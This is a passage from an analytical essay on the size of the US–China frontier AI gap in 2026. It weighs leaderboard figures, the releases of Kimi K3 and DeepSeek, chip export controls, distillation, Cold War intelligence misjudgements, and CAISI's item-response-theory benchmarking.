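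Even if the missile gap is a reason to discount warnings about Chinese AI, the remaining danger may be worth preparing for. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that American scientists were "surely right" to start the atomic bomb project in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme, even though there turned out to be no race. A Nazi bomb would have been so dangerous that even a modest chance of one justified the project. The article also raises the question of whether the scientists would have worked so vigorously if they had known that no other country had a serious programme, and it recommends collecting as much intelligence as possible about rivals' capabilities and intentions.

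## The view that China has nearly caught up

Until the summer of 2026, the conventional estimate was that the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by six to eight months. In July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", which concluded that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

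People who hold this view cite test scores that have converged and Chinese models that arrived sooner than American analysts expected. They can also point to Cold War history, because American intelligence sometimes underestimated the Soviet Union. If China is this close, wrongly assuming the United States has a safe lead could do more harm than overestimating China.

### What the leaderboards show

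The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), contains one widely quoted series. It put the best American model 9.26 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.70 percent ahead in February 2025. The scores come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In February 2025 Google's best model had 1,385 points and DeepSeek's had 1,362.

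A percentage of a chess-style rating means little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing any predicted result. The difference in points is more useful. By the usual chess formula, a 23-point lead means voters prefer the leading model's answer about 53 percent of the time.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the American lead at 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March 2026, and concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". It also revises the February 2025 lead to 5 points, or 0.4 percent, using a later version of the leaderboard that adjusts for the style of answers. The lead had therefore grown over the year, whether one starts from the original or the revised figure. "Closed" is still a fair description of its size, because the best Chinese model trailed OpenAI's best by 17 points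 in March 2026, less than the 22 points by which OpenAI's trailed Anthropic's.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's separate measure of the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June.

The 3 percent gap that China Daily reported in October comes from a 5 October note by Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst. A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), gives the scores behind it. On the LiveBench benchmark, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 percent of Anthropic's score.

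| Date | Source | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 9.3% |
| February 2025 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 1.7% |
| February 2025 | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | about 9% |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| September 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 3% |

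*The lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one. The two organisations use different tests, so their percentages are not comparable.*

The statement that China is 3 percent behind therefore describes two models on one benchmark. LiveBench is a reasonable choice, since its makers regularly add new questions that models are unlikely to have seen in training. But the same scores can make the gap look larger. Anthropic's model fell 16.6 points short of a perfect score and DeepSeek's fell 18.9 points short, or 14 percent further. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

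### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

According to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead when the United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. At the end of 2023, the best American model still led by 24 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 32 on HumanEval, a programming test. A year later, those leads were 1.6 and 3.7 points. Part of that narrowing was inevitable because the leading models were nearing the maximum scores.

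DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The company trained the model to reason by having it write several answers to each problem, comparing them using fixed rules, and reinforcing the better ones. This method did not need labelled examples or a second model to judge the answers. DeepSeek said it had used a fraction of the hardware that such a model normally requires.

American technology stocks temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in value, as investors worried that cheaper training would undermine existing businesses. R1 also raised doubts about the chip restrictions. If a Chinese company could get this close with so little hardware, limiting its hardware might not hold it back much.

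By February 2025 DeepSeek had briefly passed the best American models on Arena, according to Stanford HAI, and American and Chinese models traded places at the top of rankings several times over the following year. DeepSeek's R1 model mainly discredited the belief that catching up would take years. Sources disagree about how far behind China used to be, and therefore about how fast it caught up. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says China was once up to five years behind, while Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily, puts the earlier gap at two to three years. They agree much more closely on the current gap, which DW puts at a few months and Zhang at two or three months.

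### Kimi K3, July 2026

Eighteen months after R1, most American estimates again assumed a comfortable US lead. That spring, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as writing that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days after SemiAnalysis wrote this, on 16 July, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3.

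The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Arena's general text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. It came third on the index of Artificial Analysis, a model-testing firm, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

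The claim that the gap was now "weeks" fits that index. Kimi K3 scored between Opus 4.8, launched 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, launched 37 days earlier, so scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The same method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, which covers a wider range of abilities. Kimi K3 did particularly badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. A lag of about five months is only slightly shorter than the conventional estimate.

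Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027. Kimi K3 came close, but Fable 5 beat it on most of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. In Sebastian Raschka's comparison, the first closed model to match Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Fable 5.1. On that index, a Chinese company had passed Fable 5 by the autumn of 2026, a few months earlier than analysts had expected.

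Kimi K3 caused another sharp market reaction. Investors had been calmer in April, when DeepSeek released V4, a cheap model that also performed well. American officials responded to Kimi K3 by suggesting sanctions over the alleged theft of American models. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on an industrial scale.

Chow describes Washington as surprised and unsure what to do. Fedasiuk told him, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." Officials had to consider how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

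### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days after Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on the later stages of training. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, up from 44 for Kimi K3, which put it fourth overall and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long programming jobs, the score rose from 13 percent to 67 percent.

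The gains were uneven. The model's score on a set of research-level physics problems rose only from 23 to 25 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32 percent. In Moonshot's own tests of scientific computing, it scored 38 percent, compared with 68 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Franzen also reports allegations of paid promotion by influencers, which is another reason to prefer the independent scores.

Kimi K3 was 37 to 49 days behind the American leaders in July, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The two lags come from different indexes, but the comparison suggests that Moonshot was keeping pace rather than gaining.

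Alibaba has made similar claims about its models. In July it unveiled Qwen3.8 Max Preview, which it described as second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. In mid-November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which the company said rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not release the weights, so outsiders cannot test the claim by running the model on their own machines, as they can with Kimi.

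### When American estimates were too low

Before the bomber and missile gaps, when American intelligence overestimated Soviet forces, it had seriously underestimated Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb. In 1946 it expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 CIA analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb. *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* observes that the projections had become more precise but less accurate.

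The test came almost four years before the "most probable" date and about ten months before the earliest date the analysts had considered possible. The National Security Archive partly blames the analysts' preoccupation with Soviet intentions in general, which left little attention for the nuclear programme. The first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, came only nine months after the American one. It also shocked American officials, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

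These precedents support the view that a rival can catch up much faster than experts think. They are a weaker guide to how large such a surprise could be in AI. American analysts in 1949 had little evidence about the Soviet programme, and what they had was old, whereas anyone can test a Chinese model once its developer releases it. An error about released models can therefore last until the next release, but is unlikely to last four years.

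Sputnik is a different kind of precedent because the satellite and the rocket that carried it were real, and American intelligence had anticipated a launch. *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, by Ryan and Keeley, reports that the CIA had published two National Intelligence Estimates that assessed when the Soviet Union could launch a satellite. Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, recalled that the president had worried about such a launch for years, mainly because of what it would reveal about Soviet missiles. The launch did reveal something about them, but analysts were wrong to take a working rocket as a sign that hundreds of missiles would soon follow.

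Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, made the most systematic case against the idea that Americans always exaggerate. In two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*, he compared 51 official projections of Soviet strategic forces from the 1960s and early 1970s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The actual number exceeded the top of the projected range in 42 cases. He also showed that the total number of American strategic nuclear weapons had been falling, so the two countries were not simply racing to build more.

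Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered Wohlstetter in 1975 that both sides kept amassing weapons beyond any military purpose. The argument continued in letters published in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019). Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, defended them as neutral data. Warnke's grandson, Paul S. Warnke, replied that Wohlstetter had picked the measure that suited him. The younger Warnke wrote that, over the same years, American officials regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs and Soviet progress with multiple warheads, and that the United States was well ahead in total missile warheads.

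An essay in The New York Review of Books, written during the debate over the SALT arms control agreements, claimed that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the American "worst case". For example, it described as a false alarm the huge Soviet missile defence system that Americans had feared for more than a decade. Wohlstetter could be right about the number of missiles while his critics were right about what those missiles could do and about Soviet defences.

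The low projections did not last either. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the American force of about 2,200 ICBM warheads and was adding about 500 a year. At that pace it would have had roughly 7,000 by the mid-1980s, but *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites intelligence projections of as many as 14,000. The Cold War record therefore supports Wohlstetter's warning about complacency in the 1960s, but it does not show that rivals are generally stronger than they look.

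### What survives if leaderboards flatter the follower

Sceptics reply that leaderboards make the trailing side look closer than it is. Stanford HAI cites research showing that extra data from Arena-style votes raises a model's score on Arena-style tests. Companies also choose which results to publish. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or agents' tasks, and none tested serious mathematics or cybersecurity. Comparisons of released models also leave out any models that American laboratories are holding back.

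This objection is largely right, and CAISI's longer estimate of DeepSeek's lag is consistent with it. It rules out the claim that China has caught up in every area, but a few parts of the case for a small gap do not depend on exact scores.

Chinese models are cheap. Moonshot charges $2 for each million tokens (word fragments) that Kimi K3.1 Pro reads and $10 for each million it writes, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The saving is probably smaller in practice, because scaling01 found that Kimi K3 generally reasoned less efficiently than American models, and using twice as many tokens would cancel out the lower price. Some of the low prices may also be temporary. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) reports Lea's view that China's AI industry may not make a profit until 2030, since more than 1,100 language models compete in its home market.

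Developers are also using these models in large numbers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in the 30 days to 7 October 2026, when it handled about 85 trillion tokens. China Daily names four other Chinese models near the top. Chinese models' share of the whole market is probably smaller than their share on OpenRouter, because many customers of American companies buy directly from those companies. But American firms do build products on Chinese models. In March, the coding company Cursor acknowledged that its Composer 2 agent ran on Kimi 2.5, according to Fortune (2026).

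A model can win customers without being the best in the world, because a company that wants to run a model on its own machines cannot use the leading closed American ones, however high they score. Axios points out that Washington could protect American companies at home by restricting Chinese models and still lose users abroad.

The most important point may be that China has several strong laboratories. The lead within China changed hands during 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agents' programming tasks before Kimi K3 appeared, and DeepSeek had the highest-ranked Chinese model on LiveBench in September. One impressive model could be a fluke, or its developer could later fall behind, but several companies are unlikely to fall behind at once. This variety also makes China's progress harder to track. CAISI's spring evaluation measured DeepSeek, and the next surprisingly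 strong model came from Moonshot.

Chinese experts are more cautious than some American headlines. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models remain weaker at difficult reasoning and tool use, and that China lags in original innovation. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University said China still had to catch up in chips and the basic design of AI systems.

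### Why underrating China could be worse

After Kimi K3 appeared, Axios reported that American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Some plans depend on that lag. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, to a small group of organisations, partly so that makers of critical infrastructure could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. If those makers expect eight months and get two, they have a quarter of the time they planned for. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

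Kimi K3 scored 58 percent on CyberGym, an independent cybersecurity test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 95 percent three months later. This does not show that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos, but it is a good reason for defenders to plan for a short lag even if they think a longer one is more likely. Preparing too early wastes some money and effort, but that is less serious than the risk of leaving hospitals or power companies open to attack.

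Underrating China is the worse mistake for someone repairing software, but overrating it may be worse for someone deciding whether a new model is safe to release. If American companies skip safety tests because they think China is weeks behind when it is really a year behind, they take an unnecessary risk.

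## The view that the American lead is larger than it looks

People who think the American lead is larger than it looks usually base their argument on access to chips rather than on test scores. American companies can buy the most advanced AI chips freely. Chinese companies rely on limited domestic production and on American technology that they rent, smuggle or copy. The US government and the American laboratories are trying to stop all three practices. If they succeed, Chinese progress should slow.

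Some officials assert that the lead is large. In autumn 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of CAISI's first tests of DeepSeek that American AI dominated and DeepSeek trailed far behind. Seth (2026), however, reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July 2026 and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation.

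Nathan Lambert has less reason to want the lead to be large, because he builds open models and calls himself one of their biggest advocates. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, put the lag between open and closed models at about six months and thought it would most likely stay at six to nine months. Every few months a new open model sets off talk that the gap has nearly closed, and then the closed models gain another ability that customers will pay for. He expected the American closed laboratories to pull clearly ahead by the middle of the year.

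### From chips to capability

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, or train the same model for longer. It can also run more experiments. Researchers test new methods on small models before using them in an expensive training run, and many of the methods fail, so it helps to have enough chips to test a lot of them.

Chips also let a company serve more customers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that serving customers increasingly affects training. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek used for R1. A company whose customers use its programming agents all day can see which real tasks matter and learn from the results. Lambert considers this the first clear technical area where closed laboratories could dominate.

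Lambert also suggests why much larger American budgets have produced only a small lead. Performance tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then stays the same distance behind, whether the two have 1,000 and 10,000 chips or 100,000 and a million. The gap widens only if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's grows.

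The same reasoning can convert a compute advantage into a lag. If both sides quadruple their compute every year, a fourfold advantage corresponds to a one-year lag and a twofold advantage to a six-month lag. The three-month lag that Raschka measured in December 2026 would correspond to an advantage of only about 1.4 times. The American advantage is probably much larger than that, given how much more money American companies have, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in some other way. Those who believe in a large American lead say that Chinese developers do this mostly by using American technology.

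### Export controls and Chinese chip supply

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since then, but Chinese companies' efforts to get chips elsewhere suggest that it is still well short of what they want.

Until recently, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips located in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that chips rented this way were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required an export licence for anyone supplying American chips to a data centre abroad if the centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s.

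The rule affects Moonshot most because the company trains its models on rented chips abroad. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Larger companies are short of chips too. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), said the controls were delaying Chinese models. Tencent had announced a delay to its next model, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028.

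### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce good answers, because the developer only has to question the stronger model and train on its replies. In September Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), including more than 23 million linked to Moonshot.

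A developer can distil only a model it can query, so it cannot copy one that an American company is still building or keeping to itself. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. A company that relied entirely on distillation would have started at least six weeks behind, and would then have needed time to collect the model's answers and train on them.

Distillation also cannot copy answers that the original model refuses to give. British and American government testing institutes found that leading American models averaged 76 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic blocks advanced requests of this kind, so training on Claude's answers would have done little to improve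 Kimi's ability to handle them. The institutes switched those blocks off for their tests.

That explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have trained Kimi K3 less on such tasks. The weakness may not have lasted long, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than Kimi K3 on CyberGym, a different cybersecurity test.

A distilled model can overtake the model it learned from. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro drew on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), but it placed above Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. A developer can combine answers from several models and add training of its own. A developer that relies on distillation may therefore pass one American frontier model, though it will still find it hard to pass all of them.

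### Where the nine-month figure comes from

At the end of November 2026 Ahmed and others reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The original claim was much narrower. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that their lag could grow to nine months, from roughly three to six, if they lost all access to distillation. The article names no source, but the figure probably comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, which covered the same crackdown a day earlier.

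The estimate therefore covers only one company and assumes a complete cut-off. It also predates the rule on overseas data centres, so it probably leaves out most of the effect of losing rented chips. Ahmed's headline lists export controls among the causes, which makes the nine months look like a forecast of their combined effect. DeepSeek's researchers might well have given a higher number for losing both distillation and compute.

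The estimated gap also depends on the starting point. The researchers' nine months is a large increase from a starting range of three to six months, but CAISI had already put DeepSeek eight months behind in the spring. Adding the same three to six months to CAISI's figure would give a gap of 11 to 14 months. Comparing CAISI's eight months directly with the researchers' nine would wrongly suggest that the crackdown hardly mattered.

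People who spoke anonymously to Reuters made other forecasts the same week, about release dates rather than lags. The Business Times published the Reuters report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

| Developer | Before | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Lag of 3–6 months | Lag of 9 months | Distillation stops completely |
| Moonshot | 6 months between major models | 12 months or more | Overseas compute stops completely |
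| Zhipu | GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 | First quarter of 2027 or later | New compute rule causes delay |

*Forecasts for three Chinese developers reported in November 2026.*

Zhipu had first planned GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, for November. The company missed that date before the new rule could have had much effect, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed better safeguards against distillation.

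A delayed release also lengthens the lag. If Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, arrived in mid-July 2027 and no Chinese company released anything better than Kimi K3.1 Pro before then, the lag on Raschka's index would grow from 93 days to more than ten months. But that would require Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all to go seven months without surpassing K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot to release no smaller update like its October one.

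The condition in DeepSeek's estimate has not been met either. Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes many other Chinese developers making the same switch to Google. A complete cut-off would require every American company with a strong model to block distillation, because a follower could keep learning from any company that failed to.

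### How much distillation matters

DeepSeek's researchers and Lambert disagree about how much distillation matters. The researchers thought that losing it would set them back three to six months. Lambert writes that it is "not a panacea" and that changes to it will not determine the balance between open and closed models. He had earlier credited distillation with much of the open models' ability to keep up, but thought it was becoming less relevant as training relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns more from its own attempts than from a stronger model's answers.

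The researchers know their own training methods, which is a good reason to take their number seriously. If Lambert is right, though, the United States may have a lasting advantage, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute. A follower would gain less from copying and need more chips of its own. In that case, the rule on overseas data centres would matter more than the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

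### Weak links in the compute argument

A company that uses compute more efficiently needs less of it. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. Companies often make flattering claims about their own models, but even half of that improvement would make up for a good deal of missing hardware.

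A follower also doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, because it needs to copy only the method that worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how knowledge spreads from rich laboratories to poor ones through gossip, researchers changing jobs, and published information that lets others reconstruct a method. Such copying weakens one of the main links between compute and capability.

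American officials assert that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's technical report did not say which chips it had used, although the report on its previous model had. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation about Moonshot and Nvidia's GB300 chips. Supporters of export controls cite these allegations as evidence that China cannot do without American hardware, but if true, they are equally good evidence that China can get it despite the controls. Outsiders cannot easily count how many chips have crossed the border.

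Chinese companies are also looking for legal substitutes. Moonshot is trying to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Zhipu has begun using a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips. In Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), experts say the tighter rules reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip industry. So the controls could lengthen China's lag in 2027 and shorten it some years later.

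The results so far do not show a widening lead. Lambert himself is surprised that the American advantage in compute did not widen the lead between the second half of 2025 and the middle of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag of open models at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven months, with export controls in force throughout.

Supporters of the controls can reasonably answer that companies were still renting chips abroad and distilling American models for most of that time, so the controls have not yet had a fair test. That may be true, but then the case for a widening lead is a projection. Chip counts are an uncertain guide to the models that will be trained on them, just as what the Soviet economy could afford in 1957 was a poor guide to how many ICBMs it would build.

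### The interests behind a large lead

A large American lead is convenient for the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules and houses CAISI. Officials can cite a growing lead as proof that the controls work and a shrinking one as a reason to tighten them, so neither result would count against the policy. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and would benefit if their developers had fewer chips. The anonymous sources may also have motives, since an employee of a Chinese company whose model is late might prefer to blame the American chip controls. Lambert is harder to dismiss on these grounds, and his forecast is more modest.

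A country can also overestimate its own lead, as American analysts found when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. With AI, that mistake could affect a decision to slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer list ways Chinese developers draw on the United States besides smuggled chips and distillation, including espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in their own work. But if most of China's progress is homegrown and the real American lead is three months, American companies that paused for six months because they believed they were nine months ahead would end the pause three months behind.

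## Why tests of the same models give different gaps

In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind in tests by CAISI, which put it level with GPT-5. CAISI reran one of the tests in DeepSeek's report and got the same score, so faulty measurement is unlikely to explain the difference. The two organisations had mostly chosen different tests.

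### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of them, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, were held out. CAISI wrote PortBench itself. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation shows the part CAISI used to only a few outsiders. The other seven benchmarks are public. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking challenges, and SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software. GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience test advanced science, and the three mathematics tests use problems at high-school competition level.

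The table gives each gap in percentage points and as a ratio of odds. The odds of success are the share of tasks a model solves divided by the share it fails, so a score of 80 percent means odds of four to one.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% | 39 | 5.2 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 44% | 34 | 4.5 |
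| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 | 4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 7 | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.7 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 5 | 1.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 | – |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 | 4.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 | 1.0 |

*CAISI's scores for the strongest American model it tested and for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The odds come from the rounded scores. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from part of the test.*

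GPT-5.5 led by 33 points or more on three tests and by 7 or less on the other six. DeepSeek's report included none of those three, and someone who saw only the other six results would reasonably conclude that China had almost caught up. The omission doesn't necessarily mean DeepSeek was hiding a weakness, since it could not have run PortBench, one of the three.

### From nine scores to one

To get a single lag from these results, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which statisticians developed for human exams. When many students answer many questions, the results can be used to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

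p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities. The formula therefore implies that a stronger model's odds are higher than a weaker model's by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

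CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and the difficulty of the tests. On its ability scale, every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini 749.

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds should be about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90 percent of the time, its odds are nine to one and DeepSeek's are 0.72 to one, which is a 42 percent chance. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the time, its odds are 99 to one and DeepSeek's are about eight to one, which is an 89 percent chance. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 48 percentage points on the harder task and 10 on the easier one.

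CAISI's later reports describe the scale slightly differently, with every 400 points multiplying the odds by ten. By that definition, 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, and DeepSeek's two chances become 39 and 88 percent.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the gap in the average score is smaller than the gap on the tasks that best separate the models. Suppose a test had equal numbers of tasks that the leader solves 99, 90 and 40 percent of the time. With the same 460-point difference, the leader would score 76 percent overall and the follower 45. The actual PortBench scores are close to these, at 78 and 44, so PortBench is fairly consistent with a 460-point difference, even though its ratio of odds in the table is only 4.5.

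CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for each of the two models, which makes the difference between them uncertain by about 40 points. This covers chance variation in the answers, but not the possibility that CAISI chose the wrong tasks or that a single number describes a model poorly. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the usual tools were built for testing people. AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than tests for people, and the test-takers' abilities may cluster.

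### Tests that have become too easy

The mathematics rows show the effect of a nearly saturated test, meaning one on which the best models have almost reached the maximum score. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap between 100 and 97 percent is about one problem. GPT-5.5 could be slightly or enormously better than DeepSeek at mathematics and the scores would look the same, because the test has no harder problems for GPT-5.5 to solve.

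Odds are an unreliable way to compare models on a saturated test, because a perfect score gives infinite odds and a small change in a near-perfect score changes the odds a lot. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5's odds are 4.1 times DeepSeek's using rounded scores and 3.4 times using scores to one decimal place.

An earlier CAISI evaluation, in late 2025, also found different gaps on different tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and GPT-5 scored 89.8. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scored 87.5, so the test hardly separated the three models, and one could have used it to argue that China had already caught up that January. The models were much further apart on Cybench, a hacking test, where R1 scored 17 percent, Kimi 40 and GPT-5 74.

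When benchmarks stop being useful, testers can replace them, but then they have to decide how to join the old results to the new. SemiAnalysis chose to keep them separate. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In the present era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

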